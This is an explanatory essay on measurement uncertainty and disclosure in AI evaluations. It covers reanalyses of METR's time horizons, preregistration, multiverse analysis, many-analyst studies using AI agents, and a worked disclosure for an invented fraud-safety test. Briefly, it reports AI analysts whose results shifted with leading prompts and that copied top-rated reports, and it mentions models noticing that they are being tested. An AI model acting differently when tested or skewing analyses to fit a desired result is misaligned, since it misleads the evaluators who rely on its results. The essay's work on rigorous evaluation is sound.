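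Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorized the RE-Bench tasks. METR notes that those tasks involve optimizing code or models, which Opus 4.6 is unusually good at. If that explains the gap between the two horizons, neither is wrong, because they apply to task populations with different amounts of optimization work. A handful of tasks accounts for nearly five hours of difference.

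### Errors in the human times

The horizon also depends on how long people take to complete the tasks, and the standard analysis treats those times as exact. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR typically had about four people attempt each task and used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that had no usable human time.

METR calculated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of 4. Averaging four successful attempts reduces the first factor to about 1.6. But these errors don't fully cancel in the fit, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose length METR overestimated. An AI model that solves them therefore gets too much credit.

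Two of Barry's checks estimate the size of this bias. Capping every task length at 8 hours lowered recent 50% horizons by 10–15%. The other check, called SIMEX (simulate and extrapolate), adds more noise to the task lengths, measures how the horizon changes, and extends the trend back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, doubling the noise variance raised the horizon by about 56% on average, which implies that removing the noise would divide it by 1.56, giving 7 hours 38 minutes. The method is rough because the effect of the same added noise ranged from no change to a 150% increase across individual simulations, so the true correction could be anywhere from nothing to a 60% cut.

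METR's human times also leave out failed attempts, which makes the published horizon too short. Someone who gives up after five hours has shown that the task can take more than five hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that taking failed attempts into account raises horizons by 28–47%. Thomas Kwa wrote in a January 2026 METR note that METR leaves them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. Kwa also says that using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would raise the average times by about 25%.

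Suppose the noise correction lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, counting failed human attempts raises it by 28–47%, and the two effects multiply. The result is about 10 to 11 hours, not far below the published 12. Barry had not yet been able to account for failed human attempts, so a reader who saw only Barry's refits might conclude that the headline number was much too high.

In ErnestScribbler's analysis, including independent errors in each task's human time widens the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3.

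However, a shared error does not affect the growth rate. If every recorded time were twice the true one, every horizon would double but the doubling time would stay the same. In ErnestScribbler's variations, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, which supports Kwa's view that the trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon. An error that grows with task length would affect the growth rate. Most of the longer tasks had no human times, so their lengths were estimated, and Kwa reports a colleague's warning that systematic errors in those estimates could distort how much progress seemed to speed up in 2025.

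### Do the alternatives stay inside the interval?

METR concluded that reasonable analysis choices generally leave the horizon within its confidence interval, and that the choice of tasks contributes more uncertainty than the choice of analysis. The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives it as 5.3 to 66 hours.

The first conclusion is accurate for most of Barry's single changes, but the interval leaves out uncertainty about the choice of curve. The bootstrap fits the same kind of curve every time, so its interval shows only how much that curve would vary with other tasks. Even when an alternative estimate falls inside the interval, the interval may be in the wrong place. Suppose the true horizon is 35% below the estimate that METR's curve would give on average. On a logarithmic scale, that is about one standard error, measured on the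 lower side of the Opus 4.6 interval. If errors are normally distributed, an interval labeled 95% would then contain the true horizon about 83% of the time.

The effects of these choices can also add up. With only private tasks and the noise correction, Barry's four usable curves give 50% horizons between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes. Two of the four estimates are just below the interval's lower limit of 5.3 hours.

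Older AI models are a clearer exception. Nguyen and Fithian let the fitted relationship between human time and difficulty bend, and found that it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range were about equally hard for AI models. Increasing a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. For six AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the new fits changed the estimates substantially, and some fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest AI models, allowing the bend made almost no difference compared with a straight shared-slope fit.

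Modeling errors matter even more when they affect one AI model more than another. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes the number from METR's data file, lists a horizon of about 4.9 hours for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of 12 hours. Those two points alone imply a doubling time of under two months. If Opus 4.6's horizon is instead 7.2 hours, its value on private tasks, and Opus 4.5's stays about the same, the doubling time is four and a half months. Two AI models are too few to estimate a trend, but people do read the chart this way when a new point appears.

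METR's second conclusion, that the tasks matter more, holds up better. When METR enlarged the suite in January 2026, it went from 170 tasks to 228 and from 14 tasks of at least 8 hours to 31. The interval for Opus 4.5 had run from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, an 11-fold range. By October it was 2.7 to 10.4 hours, a 4-fold range, with almost the same central estimate. (The penalty correction came in between, so the new tasks may not account for all of the improvement.)

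Even then, the interval shows only how much the estimate might vary with a new sample of tasks like those in the suite. Kwa reports that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when METR applied the method to visual computer use, such as clicking through websites, a difference that resampling the programming tasks would not have revealed.

### Disputes over the 80% horizon and the trend

Nguyen and Fithian cite a critical reanalysis that Jonas Moss published in February 2026. Its title says that METR's data "can't distinguish between trajectories" and that the 80% horizons are "an order of magnitude off".

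One difficulty with the 80% horizon is that it has two reasonable definitions. It could be the task length at which an AI model has an 80% chance of success on a task of typical difficulty, or the length at which its average success rate is 80% across all tasks of that length, including some it never solves. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, and tasks of equal length vary so much in difficulty that a task one standard deviation easier than typical raises its chance of success from 50% to 95%. Suppose also that its log-odds of success on a typical task fall by 1.2 each time the length is multiplied by e (about 2.7). The 80% horizon is then 3.8 hours under the first definition and just over 1 hour under the second. The 50% horizon is 12 hours under both because the easier and harder tasks balance out at that length.

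Nguyen and Fithian use the second definition, and a curve fitted to all the tasks together, like METR's, is also closer to the second than to the first. The second definition is more useful for deciding which work to delegate, since nobody knows in advance which tasks will be unusually hard.

Kwa concedes a separate weakness in the 80% horizon. METR's curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit the top and bottom of the success range separately, and the 80% figure is not an independent measurement. Better results on long tasks can even lower it. Kwa agrees that a more flexible curve would be better, but says the 80% horizon was "kind of an afterthought", METR wanted a method people could easily understand, and it had too few tasks to estimate many more parameters. METR also runs about 300,000 fits to reproduce its results, so a slower method would take much more computing time. With only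 228 tasks, the lack of data is probably the best of these reasons, but Barry's shared slope uses fewer parameters than METR's method and predicts better.

The dispute over the trend involves a second curve, fitted to the horizons of successive AI models. METR says that an exponential fits much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises without limit as it approaches a particular date. It rejects curves that level off because it has seen no slowdown, and data from the early part of such a curve can't show where it would level off. This is a fair answer for the past, but METR's comparison used AI models released up to March 2025, so it can't rule out a change in the trend since then.

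The shape of the trend matters most for forecasts. Kwa puts the long-run doubling time at six to seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months. An exponential trend that starts at 12 hours in February 2026 reaches 167 hours (a month of full-time work) in spring 2027 if the doubling time is four months, and in early 2028 if it is six and a half months. Forecasts that assume accelerating growth vary even more. Kwa points to one in which changing a single poorly known parameter can move the arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

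### What METR has changed since March 2026

The critics' simplest objection was that METR had too few long tasks, and METR agreed. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the enlarged suite "nearly saturated". On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. By August it had not published horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR says it publishes only estimates it can stand behind, but it also says it doesn't have the capacity to test every release, so a missing horizon doesn't necessarily mean that the measurement failed.

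A notice like this is less misleading than a precise-looking number with an enormous interval. If an AI model passes nearly every task, its results show that the horizon is long, but the number depends mostly on the assumed curve.

On November 20, 2026, METR published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It gives results for public AI models and includes a section of robustness checks and appendices on estimating task difficulty and on diagnostics for the horizons. Newsroom America reported that METR had added tasks it estimated would take people far longer than the old ones, and that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

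The update also included work that depends on judgment, where AI models did worse. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single horizon fitted to programming tasks would not have shown these weaknesses.

Longer tasks address the shortage at the top of the suite, but their human times are harder to measure. Few people will spend weeks on a test task, so METR has to rely more on estimates. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that difficulty may not keep rising steadily with human time beyond the range of the old tasks. Another flat stretch like the one between 2 and 30 minutes would make a small improvement look like a large jump in the horizon. They recommend plotting each task's estimated difficulty against its human time, because checks that assume a straight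 line could miss such a stretch.

### Publishing a fitted score

Critics can examine METR's choices this closely partly because METR publishes its analysis code and data. Nguyen and Fithian, as well as ErnestScribbler, could refit the curves without asking METR to rerun anything. Many evaluators can't release their items, but they can usually release a table with each item's group, its covariates (here, the human time) and the number of passes and attempts. That table is enough to repeat most of Barry's refits.

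The report itself should give the equation of the curve, the likelihood or other quantity optimized in the fit, the weights, and any penalty and its strength. The penalty is easy to overlook because it may be a software default, but it can change a headline number by a fifth, as METR's case shows. The same details matter for scores from other fitted models, such as Chatbot Arena's ratings or estimates from the mixed models that NIST tested.

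The evaluator should also refit the curve under a few serious alternatives and print the results next to the headline. Good candidates are a different curve, a different set of items, and a correction for errors in any measurement that the fit treats as exact. If one alternative predicts held-out items better than the headline curve, the report should say so. For Opus 4.6, such a report might read:

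> The 50% horizon on Time Horizon 1.1 is 12.0 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66). This estimate comes from a logistic curve with a separate slope for each AI model, weights of 1/√(family size) and no effective penalty. The interval does not account for the choice of curve or errors in human times. The estimate is 8.3 hours with a shared slope, which predicts held-out tasks better, and 7.2 hours on private tasks only.

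The version of the data belongs in the same statement. In January 2026, Kwa quoted Opus 4.5's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes, with an upper limit of more than 20 hours. The October data file gives nearly the same horizon with an upper limit of 10.4 hours. A 15-hour horizon therefore looks plausible from the January figures but not from the October file.

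## Fixing the analysis in advance and reporting the alternatives

When prompts or judges are interchangeable, an evaluator can measure how much scores vary across them and include that variance in the standard error. Other choices are not interchangeable, such as whether to count a refusal that leaks some useful detail as safe. If two readers disagree about this, the average of the scores under their two definitions doesn't measure safety as either of them defines it. For choices like this, the evaluator can commit to one option before seeing the results, or calculate the score under every defensible option and publish all the scores.

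An important result needs both an analysis fixed in advance and a report of the alternatives. Fixing the analysis in advance keeps the results from influencing the choice, but readers still can't see what the other options would have given. They can if the evaluator also publishes the alternatives and didn't pick them to suit the headline result.

### Committing before the results exist

*Preregistration* means writing down the analysis before seeing the results, usually in a public registry such as OSF or AsPredicted that records the date. Vaccaro cites evidence that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than others. We would expect this if preregistration reduces selective reporting, though researchers who preregister may also differ in other ways.

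AI evaluators can commit to an analysis plan more firmly than psychologists can, because most of their analysis is code. A team can finish its grading and analysis scripts early, test them on pilot data, and compute a hash of each file, a short string that changes if anyone edits the file. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) did this for every script, and its analysis stops if a file no longer matches its hash. The paper acknowledges that only a private repository records when the plan was frozen, so outsiders can't confirm the date. Posting the hashes in a public registry would solve this.

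*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locked its predictions, pass criteria, prompts and grading scripts before the main runs. Its software aborts if the provider returns a model version other than the registered one. If the researchers later find a flaw in a criterion, they leave the locked file unchanged.

Committing to an analysis in advance matters more when an AI assistant helps with it. Ashton (2026), in *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract*, describes "invisible forking", in which an analyst asks a chatbot for one version of an analysis after another, each taking seconds, and nobody records the discarded ones. Ashton's remedy includes writing down, before the analysis, what result would count against the claim. Ashton argues from composite examples and doesn't measure how often invisible forking happens, but writing the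 statement takes little effort.

### Separate items for tuning

Evaluators often have to adjust a prompt or harness before a model can show what it can do. If they do this on the same items they later report, they inflate the score in the same way as best-of-K selection. NAAIMES, the international network of government institutes, calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in such work. It recommends three sets of items with no overlap:

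| Set | Suggested starting size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2 to 5 items | Trying things by hand and reading the responses |
| Tuning | 70–80% of items | Comparing prompts and settings |
| Evaluation | 20–30% of items | The final reported run |

NAAIMES describes the percentages as a rule of thumb, since the number of tuning items matters more than their share. On a small benchmark, the suggested split makes the reported score much less precise. If a model scores 70% on a 500-item benchmark, the standard error is 2.0 points with all the items and 4.1 points with a quarter of them. An evaluator who only needs to choose among three prompts could probably tune on 100 items and report on the other 400, which would give a standard error of 2.3 points.

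When items come in clusters, such as many versions of one math problem, each cluster should go entirely into either the tuning set or the evaluation set. Otherwise the evaluator tunes on near-copies of the evaluation items. The evaluation set also stops being independent if the evaluator changes the prompt because they dislike the score, then runs the same items again.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of how language models describe themselves, fixed every setting on development data before scoring the test data once. Before that run, the researchers also wrote down 13 expected outcomes, most with numerical limits, and the wording they would use if each one failed. Nine of the 13 came out exactly as specified. Readers can count the other four as failures only because of the written limits.

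### What the plan contains

Vaccaro has published a preregistration template for experiments with AI agents, and Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, offer a shorter one. Adapted to the invented fraud test, a plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | What the team might write |
|---|---|
| Target quantity | The share of fraud requests like these that the model answers safely |
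| Decision | The model passes if its score is at least 80% |
| Model and settings | Exact model version, provider and access dates; no system prompt; default temperature; one trial per request |
| Items | The 420 requests in the attached file, minus any that two of three reviewers call ambiguous before seeing responses |
| Empty replies | Resend once with the same settings, then count as a refusal |
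| Grader | Exact judge version and full rubric; a refusal that leaks minor details counts as safe |
| Score and interval | Share of requests graded safe, with a 95% interval for sampling error |
| When to stop | If over 5% of replies are still empty after resending, stop and repair the harness on the tuning requests |
| Pilot history | Four rubrics and two judge models, tried on 60 other requests |
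| Alternatives to report | Two exclusion rules, three graders and two weightings, in all combinations |

The pilot history addresses the objection that a team could search widely and then preregister whatever worked. A team can still lie about this history, but Vaccaro argues that a written record makes lying riskier. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) gives this kind of detail. Its plan records that three training runs in one experiment came before the freeze and ten came after, and a ledger gives the time of every later change.

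A team could also register several plans privately and reveal only the one that succeeded. Thomas and colleagues note that AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans and that OSF requires plans to become public after a set period.

Teams may depart from the plan if they report the change. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of what models leave out of medical answers, includes a table of each registered test, the test the researchers ran, and the difference. For the first hypothesis, the plan was to average the scores within each scenario and exclude empty outputs. The researchers instead analyzed individual responses and gave GPT-5.2's empty outputs a score of 4 for harmful omission. They report that under the registered rule, five of the six models met the criterion and GPT-5.2 did not (p = 0.08), which lets readers judge whether the departure mattered. Teams should also report why they made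 each change and whether they had already seen the results.

### Twelve scores from one set of answers

A *multiverse analysis* runs every defensible combination of analysis choices and reports the whole spread of results. Sara Steegen and three colleagues proposed it for psychology in 2016. For an AI evaluation, the procedure is:

1. Fix the target quantity, and remove any choice that it settles.
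2. For each remaining choice, list the options a competent evaluator could defend, with a reason for each.
3. Remove combinations that contradict themselves.
4. Run all the rest, regrading stored answers where possible.
5. Publish every result and show which choices move the score.

In the fraud test, the team could drop the 20 ambiguous requests or keep them. It could use one judge with a lenient rule for leaky refusals, the same judge with a strict rule, or a majority vote of three judges. It could also weight every request equally or every type of fraud equally. That makes 2 × 3 × 2, or 12 combinations:

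| Ambiguous requests | Grader | Equal weight for each | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Strict | Type of fraud | 72.5% |
| Dropped | Strict | Type of fraud | 74.5% |
| Kept | Majority vote | Type of fraud | 74.7% |
| Kept | Lenient | Type of fraud | 76.6% |
| Kept | Strict | Request | 76.9% |
| Dropped | Majority vote | Type of fraud | 77.1% |
| Dropped | Strict | Request | 78.5% |
| Kept | Majority vote | Request | 78.6% |
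| Dropped | Lenient | Type of fraud | 79.0% |
| Kept | Lenient | Request | 80.2% |
| Dropped | Majority vote | Request | 80.5% |
| **Dropped** | **Lenient** | **Request** | **82.0%** |

The team's headline score turns out to be the highest of the 12. On average, switching from the lenient to the strict rule lowers the score by 3.8 points, weighting types of fraud equally lowers it by 3.7, and keeping the ambiguous requests lowers it by 2.0. The report should print something like this:

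> The model answered 82.0% of requests safely under the analysis we registered in advance (95% interval 78.2% to 85.8%, sampling error only). Across all 12 registered combinations of exclusion rule, grader and weighting, the score ranged from 72.5% to 82.0%, with a median of 77.8%. Three of the 12 reached the 80% release threshold.

If the team chose its headline analysis after seeing results, the first sentence has to say so.

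The table sorts the results from lowest to highest, which is the idea behind the *specification curve*. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, the psychologists who ran the Beatles experiment, described it in a 2020 paper. The curve is usually a chart of the sorted estimates with their intervals, with marks under each point to show which options produced it. It works better than a table when there are hundreds or thousands of combinations, such as the 2,430 in Vaccaro's anchoring demonstration.

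The 2020 paper also proposed testing the whole curve at once. To apply this to two models that attempted the same items, the evaluator tosses a coin for each item, swaps the models' answers if it lands heads, then recalculates the gap under all 12 combinations and takes the median. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large the median gap tends to be when the models are equally good. If the real median gap is larger than 95% of these, it is statistically significant at the 5% level, and the evaluator didn't have to pick one combination to test.

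### How much independent analysts differ

One person listing the analysis options may miss some, so a *many-analyst study* gives the same data and question to many researchers and compares their answers.

In 2024, Albert Menkveld and a large group of coauthors published the largest such study in finance. They gave 164 teams a record of 720 million trades in European stock index futures and asked them to estimate how six features of the market had changed over time. They used the term *nonstandard errors* for the variation between teams. *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) reports that the middle half of the teams' estimates spanned a range about as wide as one team's standard error. If the two kinds of error are independent and normally distributed, and the target is the average answer the teams would give with unlimited data, one team's 95% interval would cover the target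 only about 88% of the time.

The spread of the human teams' estimates depended on the question, as Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) show in *AI "Errors"*. One question was about clients' share of trading volume, and the data marked which trades belonged to clients. The middle half of the estimates ran from −3.5% to −2.4% a year. Another question was about "market efficiency", which the teams had to define for themselves. The middle half of those estimates ran from −6.2% to 0.5%, and the extremes were −171% and 74,491%.

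Critics could object that organizers pick questions where they expect disagreement. To avoid this, Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, drew a stratified random sample of 100 published studies. At least five analysts reanalyzed the main claim of each, for 504 reanalyses in total. The results were:

- 74% of the reanalyses reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect.
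- In 34 of the 100 studies, every analyst agreed with the original conclusion.
- About a third of the estimated effects fell within 0.05 standard deviations of the original. With a tolerance four times as wide, 57% did.

If analysts had disagreed at random, a 74% agreement rate would have meant that all five analysts agreed in only about 22% of studies. The actual figure was higher, so disagreement was concentrated in certain studies. Conclusions held up more often in experiments than in observational studies, but larger samples and greater self-rated expertise made no visible difference. The analysts had all seen the original papers, which may have led them to choose methods closer to the published ones.

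Aczel and colleagues expect preregistration to reduce the bias toward strong results but to have little effect on how much results vary between analysts, because a registered analysis is only one of several reasonable ones.

### AI agents as analysts

Many-analyst studies are slow and expensive. The 164 finance teams put in roughly 27 person-years. Gao and Xiao ran a similar study with 150 copies of Anthropic's Claude Code for $1,558, using ten years of trading data for a large stock fund. The agents also disagreed, mostly about what to measure. When asked whether trading volume had changed, 90 agents measured it in dollars and found growth of about 6% a year, while 60 measured it in shares and found a decline of almost 5%. Both answers can be correct, since the question didn't specify the unit. All 150 agents found a decline in the quoted bid-ask spread, which the instructions defined, and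 the middle half of their estimates lay within 0.43 percentage points of each other.

Agents can come to agree by imitating each other. Written reviews from other AI agents did not reduce the spread in their results. Showing each agent the five top-rated reports reduced it by 80–99% among agents whose choice of measure converged, without any new evidence about which measure was better. On one question, 62 of the 87 agents that had used one measure of efficiency switched to the one the top reports used.

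Agents built on the same model also tend to make the same choices. Of the Sonnet 4.6 agents, 87% chose one efficiency measure, while every Opus 4.6 agent chose another. Huang, Menkveld and Yu ran GPT-5.2 on the original finance task 158 times. Because the trading data were confidential, the model wrote its code from a description of them. The middle 80% of estimates spanned a narrower range for the AI than for the human teams on five of the six questions, but the AI's median differed from the human median on the more complex questions. A multiverse built by copies of one model may therefore cover too narrow a range of results and center on the wrong value.

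Instructions can also influence the agents' results. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran four models on three datasets, for a total of 4,946 runs. They fixed the quantity to estimate but varied the prompt, from one that called the hypothesis probably false to one that openly encouraged the agent to look for support. A separate AI auditor rejected a third of the runs as invalid. Among the rest, the share of analyses supporting the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the two extreme prompts. The difference was largest on data from METR's randomized trial of AI-assisted programming, where agents told to find support removed outliers much more often.

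None of these studies had analysts score an AI benchmark, so their numbers don't apply directly to AI evaluations. A benchmark with an answer key leaves less room for disagreement than "market efficiency" does. But "Is this model safe?" is just as vague until someone defines a safe answer, and the clearest lesson from the studies is that precise definitions reduce the spread of results. An evaluator who uses AI agents to propose alternative analyses should use several models, word the prompt neutrally and publish it.

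### Weak points of a multiverse

A multiverse can contain bad options. When Huang, Menkveld and Yu mapped the human finance teams' choices onto a standard set of analysis paths, one estimate of the change in clients' trading revenue was about −452 billion percent a year, probably because some paths averaged relative changes in a quantity that is sometimes close to zero. Reporting a range that includes such a number as real uncertainty would be misleading. A multiverse can also omit options that matter, and readers are unlikely to notice. Thomas and colleagues argue that robustness checks offer no protection if the researcher can choose which ones to run and report.

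Evaluators can answer this objection by fixing the list of options, and the rule for including them, before seeing the results. A rule might admit only graders that agree with human reviewers on at least 90% of a checked sample. Vaccaro recommends preregistering the whole multiverse for this reason. Bertran and colleagues concede that people will still disagree about which options are reasonable, but if the report prints every row, readers can ignore the rows for any option they reject. In the fraud test, a developer who insists that every request should count equally can discard half the table. The six remaining scores span a narrower range, 76.9–82.0%, and three of them reach 80%.

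The shares and medians in a multiverse are also easy to shift by adding redundant options. If the fraud team added two graders whose verdicts matched those of the existing lenient grader, the grid would grow to 20 combinations. The proportion reaching 80% would rise from 25% to 35%, and the median from 77.8% to 78.8%, without the team learning anything. "Three of 12" therefore describes only the combinations the team listed and should not be read as a 25% probability of passing.

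The range of the 12 scores, 72.5% to 82.0%, is not a confidence interval. It leaves out sampling error because all 12 scores come from the same answers, and doubling the number of requests wouldn't reliably narrow it. Each score needs its own confidence interval. In the fraud test, the lowest limit of any of the 12 intervals is 67.6% and the highest is 85.8%. This wider range allows for sampling error whichever of the 12 analyses a reader prefers.

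### When the test must change for a new model

Preregistration suits a test that stays the same, but settings chosen for older models often don't work for new ones. A critic could reasonably say that if evaluators can't adapt the test, their results will reflect the settings rather than the model.

An analysis plan can specify in advance how the evaluation will adapt to early results. Vaccaro suggests staged plans with decision rules, such as switching to harder items if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%. In tests of dangerous capabilities, where evaluators want the model's best performance, the plan can set the amount of prompt tuning instead of the prompt itself, so that the team can still explore and readers know how much it explored. For example, the plan might allow up to 30 prompt revisions on the tuning items, followed by one run of the best prompt on the evaluation items.

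The economists Horton, Filippas and Manning doubt that committing to an analysis in advance means much when reruns are so cheap. When an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, they wrote, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes it easy to try many versions without reporting them, and that releasing the final code doesn't reveal the versions a team discarded.

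Thomas and colleagues propose registering the analysis now and running it on the next eligible model to be released, so that cheap reruns can't undermine the commitment. They tested this on two questions with known answers: what share of peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI (presumably none), and how often people ate fewer calories on the second of two days (half the time). Across 20 models and 11 configurations, they looked for configurations that produced a false effect and checked whether the same configuration also produced one on the next model. The false effect did not recur in 17 of 23 cases on the first question and 32 of 44 on the second. In the preregistered test on Grok 4.20, it did not recur in six of seven cases.

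The diet result is close to what chance would produce. A configuration counted as producing a false effect if it chose the second day for at least 53 of 100 people. If every answer were a coin toss, 31% of configurations would reach 53 by luck, and 69% of those would fall short on a new set of tosses. The observed figure was 73%, so any fresh test would probably have given similar protection. Fresh tests are still worth having, and the median wait for a new model was only about ten days.

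Evaluators who test every major release could use the same approach by freezing their protocol before a model comes out. But a frozen protocol may not suit a new model. In the experiment, Gemini 3.5 Flash, released after the registration, gave too few usable answers to the diet question under each of the 11 configurations, possibly because the frozen limit of 512 tokens was too low. The plan's rule for such cases was to exclude the model, which was fine for a study of false effects but would be useless to someone who needed to know how Gemini 3.5 Flash performs.

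If a setting turns out to be faulty, the evaluator should fix it, rerun the test, and publish both scores with the reason for the change. For example, GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on a cybersecurity benchmark because of a five-token limit, and few readers would object to replacing that score as long as the report gives both. A smaller change, such as a new prompt that raises a score from 78% to 82%, deserves more suspicion, particularly if the team made it after seeing the 78%.

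## Writing the disclosure

Registering an analysis, logging exclusions and running alternative analyses help readers only if that work appears in the published report. The report should let a reader recompute the uncertainty, or at least bound it.

Suppose a report gives only a score of 82% on 400 unrelated requests with five trials each. If the model gets the same grade every time it sees a given request, the standard error for requests like these is 1.9 points. If every request is equally hard and grades vary only by chance, it is 0.9 points. The reader can therefore place the standard error between 0.9 and 1.9 points, which may be all they need, but they couldn't do this without the number of requests.

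A file of item-level results has one row per trial, with the item's ID, its group (such as the type of fraud or the source passage), each grader's verdict and the reason for any exclusion. With that file, a reader can cluster the standard error, change the weights, reverse an exclusion or compare the model with another one item by item, all without the text of the items. A team that can't release the file can still publish the numbers of items and clusters, the clustered standard error and the within-item variance. If it compares two models, it should also publish the correlation between their item scores.

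The team has to write down what the score was meant to estimate, how they ran the model, how well the judge's verdicts match human ones, and what else they tried, because the file doesn't show any of this.

### A completed disclosure

Written up on one page, the invented fraud test might look like this. The names and some of the details are new.

| Part | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Claim | Heron 3 answers 82.0% of single-message requests for help with fraud safely. We make no claim about longer conversations or jailbreaks. |
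| Target quantity | The expected share of answers that meet our rubric's definition of safe, over English requests like these (generalized accuracy) |
| Decision rule | Release requires at least 80%. We set this before the test. |
| Items | 420 requests covering seven types of fraud, with no shared templates. We removed 20 before any run because at least two of three reviewers found them ambiguous. The model attempted 400. |
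| Trials | One per request. 11 replies came back empty. We resent those requests once and got 9 answers (8 safe). The other 2 count as refusals. |
| Model and settings | heron-3-2026-10-14 through the developer's own interface, 2–3 November 2026. No system prompt or tools, temperature 1.0, medium reasoning effort, limit of 4,096 tokens, all release safeguards on. |
| Grader | wren-2-2026-08-01 at temperature 0, with rubric 4 (attached). The last "safe" or "unsafe" in its output is the verdict. Refusals that leak minor details count as safe (14 cases). |
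| Grader check | Two people graded a random 100 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, then settled their 7 disagreements. They called 79 safe. The judge called 82 safe, including 4 that the people called unsafe. It called 1 answer unsafe that they called safe. |
| Result | 328 of 400 safe, or 82.0%. Standard error 1.9 points, 95% interval 78.2% to 85.8%. Corrected for the grader check: 79.0%, 95% interval 73.5% to 84.5%. |
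| What the intervals cover | Both cover new requests and new answers. The corrected one also covers the judge's errors. Neither covers other prompts or harnesses. |
| Alternatives | Across all 12 registered combinations of exclusion rule, grader and weighting: 72.5% to 82.0%, median 77.8%, three at 80% or above. |
| Tried beforehand | Four rubrics and two judges, on 60 other requests. No other version of the model attempted these 400. |
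| Registered plan | Public since 20 October 2026. One departure: we added the grader correction after seeing the results. |
| Files | Public: code, rubric, 10 example requests, and a row for each request with its ID, type, exclusions and verdicts. Withheld: the other requests and all the answers. A government institute has read them and confirms the counts. |
| Conclusion | The test does not show that Heron 3 meets the 80% requirement. |

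The corrected score comes from the grader check. In the sample of 100, the judge called 82 answers safe and the people called 79 safe, so the judge was 3 points too lenient. Subtracting 3 from the headline 82% gives 79%. To find the standard error, count the judge's error as +1 when it calls an unsafe answer safe, −1 for the reverse and 0 when it agrees with the people. These errors have a variance of 0.049, so

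SE = √(0.79 × 0.21/400 + 0.049 × (1/100 − 1/400)) ≈ 0.028,

or 2.8 points. The first term is the sampling error that would remain if people had graded all 400 answers. The second is there because they graded only 100. NAAIMES, the network of government institutes, suggests a method of this kind, called prediction-powered inference, for tests that rely on a judge.

Readers can also use the page to dismiss some worries. For example, the 2 replies that stayed empty could lower the score by at most half a point.

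### What the published standards require

Several groups have published lists of what such a page should contain. The most detailed is *STREAM (ChemBio)* by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), who consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. STREAM has 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, and a report earns 0, 0.5 or 1 point on each. The information has to be in the report itself, so a company that cites a benchmark but leaves out the human scores published with it gets no credit for those scores.

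| Standard | Status | Tests it covers | Requirements on analysis and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Voluntary, from researchers | Chemical and biological benchmarks | Item count and how any subset was chosen; grader and its agreement with people; an interval or standard error; number of runs; results under other conditions, or an explanation of why there are none |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary, draft | Automated benchmarks, mainly of capabilities | A stated objective; confidence intervals or standard errors |
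| NAAIMES guidance | Voluntary, from government institutes | Automated tests, mainly of capabilities | Standard errors or intervals; settings tried and discarded, with reasons; judge checked against people; full logs, model version, provider and code version |
| EU code of practice, Appendix 3 | Voluntary to sign, but linked to a binding law | General-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Internal validity, external validity and reproducibility |

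NIST published a draft of AI 800-2 on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31. The draft asks for confidence intervals or standard errors, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. NAAIMES still cited the draft in July, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. Princeton's *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment on the draft, urged NIST to make reliability an objective in its own right, alongside accuracy. NIST's separate report AI 800-3 covers the statistics in more depth. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened comments on another draft, about measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task.

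The NAAIMES guidance came out in July 2026, when the network met in Seoul. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as the network's first document of this kind. The NAAIMES guidance is the most useful of the four on discarded settings. It recommends that evaluators record each change to a prompt or setting, why they made it and how it affected the results. It also recommends reporting any sign that the model noticed it was being tested.

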